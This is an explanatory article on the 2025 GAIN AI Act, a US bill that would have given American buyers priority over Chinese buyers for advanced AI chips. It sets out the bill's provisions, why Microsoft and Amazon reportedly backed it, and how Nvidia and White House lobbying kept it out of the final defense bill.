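# Microsoft, Nvidia and the GAIN AI Act of 2025

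## What the GAIN AI Act would have required

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or GAIN AI Act, was a bill in the US Congress that would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and about two dozen other countries. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, fought the bill, while Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, publicly supported it. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, as Lawfare recounts.

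### Chips, licences and the defense bill

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, lead in designing them, and contract manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. A few cloud providers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, buy most of the chips, install thousands of them in data centers and rent out the computing power. Start-ups and universities mostly rent because they cannot afford to buy the chips, according to *The GAIN AI Act in Context*, by the think tank American Action Forum. The think tank puts the US share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue at 47% and China's at 13%.

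The US government restricts where the chips can go because they have military as well as civilian uses. An export licence is permission from the Commerce Department to ship a controlled product to a given foreign buyer. The department sorts products into numbered classes, sets which destinations need a licence for each class, and grants or refuses applications. Nvidia responded to the limits on China by designing weaker chips that stayed within them, including the H20. In 2025 the Trump administration planned to block the H20 too, then let the sales go ahead. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the bill as an attempt to deal with that reversal. Officials normally consider what a foreign buyer might do with a product, but the bill would also have required them to consider whether an American buyer wanted it.

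The bill's sponsors attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets funding levels and legal authorities for the US military. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so lawmakers use it to pass measures that might never get a vote of their own. In a letter to congressional leaders on 5 September 2025, John Neuffer (2025), head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that the chip provision had skipped the usual committee review.

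### From order to licence

Several versions of the bill circulated between September and November 2025. The most developed is S. 3150, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced on 6 November with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators. This section follows its text and notes where the previous week's House bill, H.R. 5885, also titled *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), differs.

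Coverage turns on a number that export officials call total processing performance. Tom's Hardware, in *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), explains the calculation: take the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply it by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, which is roughly the score of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Under both bills a chip is "advanced" if it meets any one of these tests:

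- a total processing performance of 4,800 or more;
- a score of 2,400 or more with a performance density of at least 1.6, or a score of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2 (density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters);
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, bandwidth to other chips of at least 1,100, or a sum of the two of at least 1,700.

Chips in the Commerce Department's existing classes for advanced AI processors also count. A chip can therefore fall well short of the bill's 4,800 threshold and still need a licence. The H20 counts because of the bandwidth test, since its designers had cut its processing power but left its memory fast. Both bills exclude chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers.

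The Act would have required a licence for any sale to a buyer that was located in a "country of concern" or had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in one, so a Chinese firm could not have avoided the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. The countries of concern were those on two existing export-control lists, which cover states under a US arms embargo, plus Hong Kong and Macau.

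Before applying for the licence, the chipmaker has to give public notice that the chips are for sale and allow American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them. H.R. 5885 sets the period at 15 days without specifying business days. Under the right of first refusal, an American buyer who asks for all or part of the batch goes ahead of the foreign customer if the buyer takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. The House bill also requires the American buyer to accept the terms on offer. If several Americans want the same chips, neither bill lets a federal official choose among them.

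The seller must also certify three things about its wider business:

- It has no current backlog of American requests for the same chip or a comparable one.
- It cannot reasonably foresee that the sale will, within 12 months, create such a backlog or reduce production capacity for American customers.
- It is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gives Americans.

If the certification is missing, the Commerce Department must refuse the licence. But neither bill requires the department to approve a sale once the seller has certified everything, and officials could still refuse it on security grounds.

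Much depends on the definitions of "backlog" and "comparable". Both bills define a backlog as a documented request, such as a purchase order, that the seller has not filled or will not be able to fill within commercially standard lead times. An ordinary wait for a chip that takes months to make is therefore not a backlog. Brookings warned in *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) that a company with cautious delivery estimates could clash with regulators who take a stricter view of "standard". S. 3150 defines a comparable chip as one that uses a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply. Unfilled American orders for one of Nvidia's best chips might therefore block the sale of a much weaker one to China, if the two compete for the same factory lines.

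### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a Chinese firm orders 10,000 data-center chips from an American chipmaker. The chipmaker posts its notice and waits 15 business days.

If American buyers ask for 2,000 of the chips and sign contracts in time, they get them. If the chipmaker can deliver those on a normal schedule, has no other late American orders, and expects none in the coming year, it can certify this and apply for a licence to send the remaining 8,000 to China. If the Commerce Department grants the licence, the rule will have reduced the Chinese firm's order and delayed it by a month or so, but not blocked it.

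If Americans ask for all 10,000, none are left to export to the Chinese firm. The firm can order again, but if Americans also take every later batch, it will never receive any, and the rule will work as an undeclared ban.

A smaller order could have the same result. If, in the first case, one American start-up also had a purchase order for 500 comparable chips that the chipmaker could not fill within the standard lead time, the chipmaker would have a backlog and could not truthfully certify. All 8,000 remaining chips would then have to stay in the United States or go to a country that is not on the list, because the bill does not scale the blocked quantity to the size of the American shortage. This clause would hardly matter in a market with spare supply, but when Americans are waiting for chips, it would do far more to stop exports than the notice period would.

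### The exemption for trusted US companies

Both autumn bills also contain a clause that loosens export controls. Existing rules require licences to export AI chips to some countries that are not countries of concern, including several Gulf states. The bills would lift that requirement for a "trusted United States person", provided the company keeps ownership and control of the chips once they are running. A cloud provider with this designation could therefore equip its own data center in such a country without a licence, but the exemption would not cover selling the chips to a local company.

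To earn the designation, a company would need physical and cyber security measures against theft and diversion, and would have to pass an annual audit or attest that it complied. It could not place most of its covered computing power outside the United States. The bills measure that share by total processing performance, so a company could not satisfy the limit by keeping many old chips at home and sending the powerful ones abroad. An entity based in a country of concern, or doing most of its business there, could own no more than 10% of the company. S. 3150 adds a preference for companies that buy chips and components from plants supporting the revival of American chipmaking.

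The benefit goes to companies that own and operate chips. A chipmaker that sells its products to others gets little from it directly. Neither of the amendments the sponsors filed in September contains the clause.

### How the text changed

The GAIN AI Act became public on 2 September 2025, when the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee released a draft defense bill that included it. Tom's Hardware interpreted the draft as giving American buyers priority over all foreign buyers, including those in Britain and the rest of Europe, and as banning the export of any chip that scored 4,800 or more. Supporters encouraged this broad reading. Chris MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described a duty to serve US customers before selling chips "abroad".

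The amendment that Banks and Warren filed the same day, printed in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), is narrower on both points. It requires a licence for most of the world but exempts three groups of countries, made up largely of allies and partners. The duty to put Americans first applies only to sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to countries that host, or intend to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence bases. The figure of 4,800 appears only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force, which urges the Commerce Department to deny licences for chips that powerful. Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, offered a nearly identical amendment for the House defense bill. That amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), repeats the statement and also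 puts 4,800 into the definition of covered chips.

The committee draft differed from the Banks–Warren amendment, so the press may have read it correctly. Tom's Hardware and Reason, in *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025), both list a condition that the amendment lacks, that foreign buyers must not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their own home market. The text that the Senate passed on 9 October kept this condition. The law firm Baker Botts lists it in its summary, *"America First" for AI Chips*, alongside the right of first refusal, the backlog test and the rule on prices. By then supporters described the reach more narrowly. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* describes American customers as coming before "countries of concern" rather than before all foreign buyers.

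The vote was 77 to 20, but it is weak evidence of how many senators favored the chip rule, because they were voting on the whole defense bill. The GAIN AI Act had been added in a package of amendments that its managers considered noncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House bill had no matching provision. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, had tried to add one, but House leaders kept it from a floor vote. Negotiators from the two chambers would have to decide whether to keep the Senate's provision.

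Meanwhile, the sponsors reintroduced the measure as separate bills. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 5885 on 31 October, and S. 3150 followed on 6 November. The table compares both bills with the September amendment.

| | Banks–Warren amendment, 2 September | H.R. 5885, 31 October | S. 3150, 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales that need a licence | To all countries outside three exempt groups | To buyers based in, or owned from, a country of concern | Same as H.R. 5885 |
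| Sales where Americans come first | To embargoed countries and hosts of their bases | All sales that need a licence under the bill | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Role of the 4,800 score | Policy statement only | Part of the definition | Part of the definition |
| Chips not meant for data centers | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Time for Americans to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
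| Price and quantity in the notice | Required | Left to later regulations | No duty to disclose prices, contract terms or customers |
| Definition of "backlog" | None | Documented order, late by commercial standards | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Forecast of future shortages | No time limit | 12 months | 12 months |
| Trusted-company exemption | No | Yes | Yes, with a preference for sourcing that supports US chipmaking |

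Several of these changes address complaints in Neuffer's letter. He argued that the September text would cover chips for gaming consoles, extend restrictions to more than 140 additional countries, and force companies to publish confidential prices. He added that it might count normal production time as a backlog and let any American halt a sale merely by signaling interest. The autumn bills limited the rule to data-center chips and a fixed list of countries, defined a backlog, and required would-be buyers to follow through. Both dropped the condition on competing with American companies abroad. S. 3150 also protected commercial secrets and exempted chips that a company designs and makes only for its own use. The sponsors kept the all-or-nothing backlog test, under which one late American order could still stop an entire shipment.

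Neither separate bill has become law. H.R. 5885 went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and S. 3150 to the Senate Banking Committee. Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026) that Banks was still promoting S. 3150 in March 2026, months after the defense bill had passed without it.

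## Why Microsoft and others supported the bill

### Who took which side

The main account of corporate support for the GAIN AI Act is Ramkumar's *Amazon and Anthropic support the GAIN AI Act*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 13 November 2025, a week after Banks introduced S. 3150. It reported that Amazon was joining Microsoft in backing the bill. Microsoft had endorsed it publicly. Unnamed sources told the Journal that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, was also in favor. Meta, Google and President Trump had taken no position at that point. Reuters summarized the article but could not immediately verify it, and Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its requests for comment, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s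 exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

The evidence for Microsoft's support is press reporting rather than the company's own words. The Reuters summary gives no speaker, wording or date for the endorsement. A release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025), lists the senators behind the bill but no companies. The date matters because the bill changed substantially between September and November, and Microsoft had more reason to like the later text.

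### The case for serving Americans first

Banks argued that the United States should use its technology to strengthen its own economy and security "before sending it to adversaries overseas". His cosponsors were the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrats Warren, Chris Coons and Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader. With Banks, that made three senators from each party. Warren talked more about small buyers. When the Senate passed the measure in October, she said in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that start-ups and small businesses should not have to wait in line behind China's tech giants.

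The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a fuller argument in a letter to senators on 9 September 2025, co-signed by American Compass, a conservative think tank. After an advanced AI processor is made, it has to be packaged, which means mounting it on a shared base with stacks of fast memory. Few plants can do this, and ARI (2025) cited analysts who expected packaging to remain a bottleneck through 2028. It added that in late 2024 Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Blackwell, had sold out about 12 months ahead. ARI argued that in a market that tight, smaller American buyers are served last.

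Although the H20 is much weaker than the chips that American companies want most, ARI argued that it and the Blackwell variants the administration was considering allowing into China need the same memory, base materials and packaging lines. A packaging slot used for a chip for China is therefore not available for one that an American customer has ordered. The definition of "comparable" chips in S. 3150 rests on the same reasoning.

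Nvidia denied that American customers were going short of chips. ARI quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling investors in August 2025 that "Everything's sold out". It also argued that if chips were as plentiful as Nvidia claimed, the bill should do Nvidia little harm, because the company could fill every American order, certify that it had done so and keep exporting. If chips were scarce, ARI argued, Americans needed priority, and Nvidia's objection amounted to wanting to sell to China while Americans waited.

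This is a good answer to the charge that the bill was unnecessary, but it understates how much the bill would have delayed sales in a well-supplied market. The seller would still have had to wait weeks for the notice period to end, and one late order could have held up a whole shipment. ARI also wrote that Nvidia "would be allowed to proceed" with foreign sales once it had met American demand. The bill did not guarantee that, since the Commerce Department could still refuse the licence.

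Two of ARI's examples are weaker than the argument they support. US rules already barred Blackwell chips from China when the queue for them built up in late 2024, so Chinese firms were not ahead of American start-ups in that queue. ARI also cited reports that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of high-end Nvidia chips into China within three months. Those reports suggest strong Chinese demand, but smugglers do not apply for export licences, so a new licence condition would not have stopped them.

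Some supporters cared at least as much about keeping the chips from China as about getting them to Americans. Reuters linked the bill to fears that China would use advanced AI to strengthen its military. The scarcity argument was useful to people with that fear because they only had to point to an American who wanted the chips, without showing that any particular Chinese buyer had military ties.

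The senators and ARI spoke mostly about start-ups and universities, while the companies that reportedly backed the bill included Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers. These interests overlap, since most start-ups rent computing power and would benefit if Microsoft and Amazon had more to rent out. But the bill did not set priorities among American buyers, so a start-up that ordered its own chips would have moved ahead of a Chinese firm but could still have waited behind Microsoft. The start-up's leverage would have come from the backlog test, which would have given Nvidia a reason to fill small American orders if it wanted to export.

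### What the companies stood to gain

The press summaries of the Journal article do not quote Microsoft, Amazon or Anthropic on their reasons, and their accounts of motive are mostly reporters' inference. Outlook Business's *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* says each firm was pushing for policies that would give it an edge over its rivals. An analyst at the research firm Futurum Group told the Journal that tension between Nvidia and the big cloud providers was usually about products and prices. Shanthi M's *Did Amazon And Microsoft Just Turn On Nvidia?* repeats the analyst's further remark that "right now that tension is getting more complicated."

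One likely benefit was earlier access to chips. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* said the law would give companies like Amazon and Microsoft priority, but they would have had priority only over buyers from countries of concern. The bill gave every American buyer the same right, although a company with cash and data-center space ready would have found it easier to commit to a purchase within 15 business days.

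The value of the priority depends on how many chips China would otherwise have bought. China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue, a little over a quarter as much as the United States. As a rough guide, if Nvidia had redirected all its Chinese sales to American buyers, their supply would have grown by about a quarter, and Microsoft would have had to share the increase with the other buyers. The extra chips would have been welcome in a shortage but worth much less once supply caught up with demand.

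The exemption for trusted American companies could have helped cloud providers more and for longer, since they would not have had to apply for licences for their data centers abroad, whether or not chips were scarce. *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025), from the financial-markets site investingLive, reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic favored this clause and that it might give them a competitive advantage. The article summarized the companies' position without quoting them.

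The order of events fits that account. The amendments that the sponsors filed in September had no such exemption. By 23 October they had revised the bill, and Banks said "we've made it stronger in a lot of ways", according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025). The House version, which contained the exemption, followed eight days later, and the Journal reported the companies' support two weeks after that. The sponsors may have added the exemption to win over the cloud providers, or to answer the complaint that the September text would hinder American companies in friendly countries. The dates don't show which, especially as Microsoft may have endorsed the bill before the Journal reported its support.

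### Microsoft's earlier stance on export controls

Earlier in 2025, Microsoft had campaigned against the AI diffusion rule, a chip export control that the Biden administration issued in January and the Trump administration later dropped. The rule sorted countries into tiers. A small group of close allies could buy AI chips fairly freely, while most other countries, including friendly ones, faced import limits.

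In February Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, published a blog post asking the Trump administration to change the rule. He complained that it capped exports to "many fast-growing and strategically vital markets" (Thurrott, *Microsoft Calls on U.S. to Ease AI Export Restrictions*). His examples included Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, Semafor reported. Smith predicted that countries unable to get enough American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers, and compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G telecommunications. Microsoft wrote that the rule, if left unchanged, would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" (TechRadar, *Microsoft warns Trump against ‘strategic misstep’ in AI race*).

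Smith spoke about the subject again in July, after the White House agreed to a chip deal with the UAE that included promises to prevent diversion. Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025) reports that Smith wanted the government to use that deal as a template for other countries and to avoid restrictive controls. He proposed "a trusted cloud, a trusted data center", with American companies working alongside local partners.

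Microsoft then appeared to change sides by supporting a new export restriction. In *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, groups the bill with the diffusion rule as restrictions that would hold back American chipmakers abroad without helping national security. Nvidia drew the same comparison, according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*

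For a chipmaker, the GAIN AI Act does resemble the diffusion rule, since both reduce the number of foreign customers it can freely supply. But the two would have affected a cloud provider quite differently. In February, Microsoft complained that the diffusion rule put "quantitative limits" on American companies' data centers in friendly countries. Under that rule, even an American cloud provider with the government's approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the top tier of countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that tier. The autumn versions of the GAIN AI Act kept something like the first limit but neither of the other two. They would have given Microsoft much of what Smith had asked for, without reviving the part of the diffusion rule he had attacked.

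The September amendment is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's record because it had a wider licence requirement and no exemption. The version the Senate passed in October is also harder to reconcile, because its condition on competing with American companies would have made American chips less attractive in the very countries Smith worried about losing. Microsoft's positions are fairly consistent if it waited for the revised text before endorsing the bill, but if it endorsed either of these versions, it accepted much of what it had criticized in February.

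Supporting the bill is still somewhat at odds with Smith's warning in February that customers who could not get American chips would buy Chinese ones and help China's industry grow. Chinese firms are the most likely to do that. One can answer that the security risk of selling to China outweighs the lost business, or that China will build up its own chipmakers whatever the United States does. Both replies are reasonable, but accepting either one means conceding that denying people American chips can be justified despite the drawbacks, which Smith had played down in February.

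### The chips for the United Arab Emirates

On 3 November 2025, ten days before the Journal article, Microsoft said it would send Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to the UAE as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment there. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) contrasted the plan with Trump's statement that such chips would not leave the United States. The Commerce Department had granted the export licences in September. Microsoft said they covered computing power equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a model from 2020. It planned to send GB300s, which are far more powerful chips from the Blackwell generation, so it would ship far fewer of them.

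The UAE is not a country of concern, so the priority rule would not have applied to this shipment. The exemption could have applied, in which case Microsoft would have needed no licence. In July, Smith had said that companies like G42, an Emirati AI firm in which Microsoft had invested, should also be able to qualify. The bill reserved the exemption for American companies, so it would have made it easier for Microsoft to expand, but not for its local partner.

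The shipment is also hard to reconcile with the scarcity argument. ARI's president, Brad Carson, had said in September that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. can't use", as MacKenzie reported. A GB300 sent to Abu Dhabi uses as much packaging capacity as one sent to Virginia, and an American start-up on a waiting list is no better off if the buyer ahead of it is Microsoft. Microsoft can use its foreign data centers to serve American customers, and it can keep the chips out of Chinese hands. Those are reasons to trust Microsoft with the chips, but they don't shorten the start-up's wait. The bill's supporters needed the scarcity argument to put Chinese buyers last and the trust argument to let American cloud providers keep building abroad.

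Microsoft supported a restriction on Nvidia's sales to China but reportedly sought changes to another part of the same defense bill that could have affected its own investments there, which suggests that it was not simply becoming tougher on China. In October 2025 senators were considering an amendment that would let the Treasury Department block American investments in sensitive Chinese technologies. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Microsoft's home state of Washington, held it up, reportedly at the company's urging. She relented after other senators promised that negotiators would address Microsoft's technical concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft, politically connected, seeks to alter Chinese investment provision in defense bill*. The newspaper could not find out exactly what those concerns were, though a congressional source said they involved one definition.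 Microsoft did not comment.

Anthropic, which also supported the bill, already favored strict chip controls before the GAIN AI Act existed. In April 2025 it had publicly backed the diffusion rule that Microsoft wanted changed. It also rented most of its computing power from cloud providers, so it would have gained indirectly if they had obtained more chips.

### How far the split with Nvidia went

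Microsoft and Anthropic reportedly wanted to put Nvidia's Chinese customers last in line, and Nvidia was lobbying to defeat the bill, but the three companies still did business together. On 18 November 2025, five days after the Journal article, they announced a partnership. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, running on Nvidia chips, and said that it might contract for up to a gigawatt more. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.

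The announcement probably was not a reaction to the Journal article, because large companies negotiate deals of this size over months. It does show that none of the three companies saw the bill as a reason to abandon the deal. The deal may have strengthened Microsoft's interest in the priority rule, because Microsoft now needed enough Nvidia chips for Anthropic as well as its other customers.

In July 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia both joined Meta and more than 20 other technology companies in urging the US government not to broadly restrict open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*).

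## Why Nvidia and the White House opposed the bill, and how it was dropped

### Nvidia and the chip industry

Nvidia criticized the bill two days after it became public. In a statement that Tom's Hardware published on 4 September 2025, the company accused pundits of "feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply". It said its foreign sales took nothing from US customers and enlarged the market for many American businesses. In a second statement that week, quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*, a spokesperson said "We never deprive American customers" and added that the bill would hurt competition worldwide "in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips."

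The warning about mainstream chips was fair for the September drafts but applies poorly to the November bills, which covered only data-center chips. Nvidia did not soften its criticism after the text changed. In December, Jensen Huang called the bill "even more detrimental to the United States" than the diffusion rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. That claim is hard to defend, because the diffusion rule would have banned exports to China and capped sales to most of the world.

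The White House agreed with Nvidia about supply. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. The bill's supporters responded by citing Huang's own remark to investors that everything was sold out. A group of former officials and other security experts added in a letter to Congress that AI labs around the world needed more computing power, according to MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*.

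The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill and asked Congress to leave it out of the final defense bill. Neuffer argued that American chip companies use foreign sales to help pay for research and new equipment, so a rule that stalled those sales would weaken the industry it was meant to help. Foreign customers would also see American supply as unreliable and look elsewhere, possibly well before anyone refused a licence. Because the bill would set its performance thresholds in law, it would keep restricting chips long after they had stopped being advanced.

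Neuffer also wrote that companies could not comply in practice, because they would have to certify that no American wanted the chips. The House amendment referred only to a "backlog of requests", but it did not define the term, so one unfilled request might have counted. The November bills addressed several of the association's complaints, but in December Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* still listed the association among the opponents.

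One of its objections still applied after the redrafting. Neuffer pointed out that there was little US demand for some of the covered chips. The backlog test could still block their export because of late orders for other chips made on the same production line. ARI regarded that as the purpose of the test, but a chipmaker would see it as a lost sale, with no certainty that the freed capacity could go to the waiting customer.

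The Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI (2025), which represents 80 technology companies, was more worried about the licensing office. ITI wrote on 8 September that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already had too few resources, and that the new certifications would add to the strain while Chinese competitors faced nothing similar. It preferred a $122 million budget increase for the bureau. The text of the House amendment partly supports this complaint. The House Rules Committee copy gives the bureau 90 days to write regulations, set up an online portal where Americans could view proposed sales and request the chips, and devise measures of backlogs and lost capacity, but it provides no money for any of this work.

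### Sacks's argument about market share

David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, judged export controls by their effect on American companies' share of the world market. CSIS quotes him asking of each proposal, "What maximizes our global market share?" On this view, a delay can do as much harm as a refusal, because customers who can't get American chips soon will buy from Huawei, a Chinese maker of competing AI chips, which "will fill out purchase orders as American companies fill out forms." Sacks feared that in five years much of the developing world would be running Chinese AI models on Huawei hardware.

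Sacks was talking about export controls in general, and his example was the developing world rather than China. His argument was a reason to oppose the September drafts, which would have required licences for most countries. Banks replied that month that the bill "will not restrict chip exports to our allies" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025). His amendment exempted close allies, but many of the countries Sacks had in mind were not on the exempt lists. By November the bill applied only to buyers from countries of concern, so it no longer covered most of the developing world.

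The administration had a different argument for sales to China itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that China will find it harder to overtake the United States in chips if it depends on American technology. On this view, every American chip that a Chinese firm buys deprives Huawei of a sale and of money it could have spent on improving its products. Supporters of the bill thought more about what the Chinese firm would do with the chip. A sale that holds back China's chip industry may well help its AI industry, and the two sides were weighing one against the other.

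Officials also feared the bill would conflict with the administration's deals on chip sales to China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration had recently let some of these sales resume in return for a share of the proceeds, which Reason puts at 15% of revenue. If American buyers could claim the chips first, or one late American order could stop a shipment, the government could not be sure that the sales it had agreed to would go ahead.

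### The criticisms from Brookings and CSIS

Brookings focused on the right of first refusal. A Chinese buyer who knew that an American buyer could take the chips even after a deal was made would offer less, or would go first to a supplier whose promises were firm. Brookings concluded that the rule would lower the price of American chips abroad and at home.

Another part of the bill makes the effect at home plausible. A chipmaker might want to offer the Chinese buyer a discount to make up for the risk of losing the deal. The bill forbade better terms for foreigners than for Americans, so the chipmaker would have had to offer the discount at home too, or not at all. The effect would be smaller in a severe shortage, because Nvidia could sell the same chips to an American at full price and would hardly need the Chinese buyer.

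Brookings added that the public notices would give foreign chipmakers useful information about their American rivals' deals. This objection was stronger against the September amendment than against S. 3150, which no longer made sellers disclose prices. Even without prices, though, competitors could learn from a notice that a batch of chips was for sale.

It also found the wording too vague. If an unexpected problem at a factory in Taiwan led to a backlog of American orders after a sale, officials might decide in hindsight that the exporter should have foreseen it. An exporter afraid of that would avoid some legal sales.

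Brookings also doubted that American AI companies lacked chips. It quoted Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who said on 29 October that over the past few years the company had been "short the space or the power" rather than processors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said much the same a day later, though he thought the bottleneck might move to chips at some point. Their remarks were awkward because both companies had reportedly backed a bill about chip shortages. Brookings disclosed that both are donors, so its article went against the reported position of two of its funders.

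Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for CSIS, called the GAIN AI Act protectionist. He wrote that export controls began as a way to keep the most advanced chips from China, whereas the bill would ration weaker chips that China could otherwise buy, to benefit American customers. He also expected the paperwork to slow deliveries to both American and foreign customers, and warned that export controls already made companies spend effort designing worse chips.

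Supporters hardly disputed the economic motive, and ARI spoke openly of protecting American market interests. But protectionism usually shelters a country's producers from foreign competition, while this bill would have favored American chip buyers at the expense of American chipmakers. The policy statement in the House amendment treated the two aims separately. It called for refusing exports of the most powerful chips regardless of American demand, and for holding back weaker ones only while Americans were waiting for them. Howell's description fits the rule for weaker chips, which was the part that would have bound exporters.

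### The campaign from September to November

By 9 September, both sides were lobbying harder. That day, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) quoted supporters who called the bill "measured, technical, and time-sensitive". The House passed its own defense bill the next day.

House leaders had refused to allow a vote on Moolenaar's chip amendment. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members can offer to a bill like this one. Its list included a different China-related proposal from Moolenaar, a ban on federal research awards for people and institutions tied to hostile foreign entities, so the leaders had no general objection to him or to China measures.

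They blocked most amendments, not just the one on chips. *How Donald Trump Stole Congress* (2025), by the House Rules Committee's Democratic staff, reports that nearly 80% of amendments were refused in that Congress, and 64% of bipartisan ones since Mike Johnson became Speaker in 2023. The report is a partisan attack on Johnson, and its figures cover all bills rather than the defense bill alone. Still, refusal was so common that blocking the chip amendment is weak evidence that Nvidia or anyone else had persuaded them to do it.

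Senate Republicans were divided over the bill. Tom Cotton, the third-ranking Republican, endorsed it on 11 September, but by 26 September Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to take it out of their defense bill. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* lists Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the Armed Services Committee, among the provision's backers, so Sacks was asking his party's senators to overrule their committee chair. The Senate kept the provision when it passed the defense bill in October.

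The White House then turned to the negotiations between the two chambers. On 19 November Axios' *Scoop* reported, citing four unnamed sources, that administration officials were calling key lawmakers, including House majority leader Steve Scalise, and telling them to oppose the measure. Sacks had led the effort until then, but now the Office of Legislative Affairs, the White House staff who deal with Congress, backed him. Axios rated the bill's chances as "slim to none". Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) confirmed the campaign the next day from its own sources.

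### How the bill fell out

On 3 December, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the measure out of the defense bill. The full article, which Transport Topics reprinted as *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, attributed this to one person familiar with the text and cautioned that the text could still change. Nextgov/FCW reported the same news, citing two sources. The final defense bill had no chip-priority rule.

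None of these reports quotes a negotiator explaining the decision, but Huang publicly called it "wise". On the day the news broke, he was in Washington, where he visited Johnson's office, met Trump and talked to Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, where S. 3150 was pending. The National (2025) reports that he pressed the senators to drop the provision. John Kennedy of Louisiana, a Republican on the committee, skipped the meeting and told reporters that he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on sales to China, according to Fortune (2025). Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted Huang to testify in public and under oath.

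Huang's visit to Trump probably was not decisive, although TechRadar notes that lawmakers removed the measure not long afterward. Bloomberg published its story at 12:50 p.m. Washington time on the day of the visit, and Axios had all but concluded two weeks earlier that the bill would fail.

### Did lobbying decide it?

Nvidia spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly eight times the $640,000 it spent in 2024, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. About two-thirds of that was spent in the second half of the year. Legis1 puts third-quarter spending at $1.9 million. Spending fell to $1.46 million in the fourth quarter, when negotiators were deciding the bill's fate. The filing that reports the fourth-quarter figure, reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, lists the Senate's GAIN AI amendment along with a chip-tracking bill, export regulations,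 quantum computing and energy, and does not divide the money among them.

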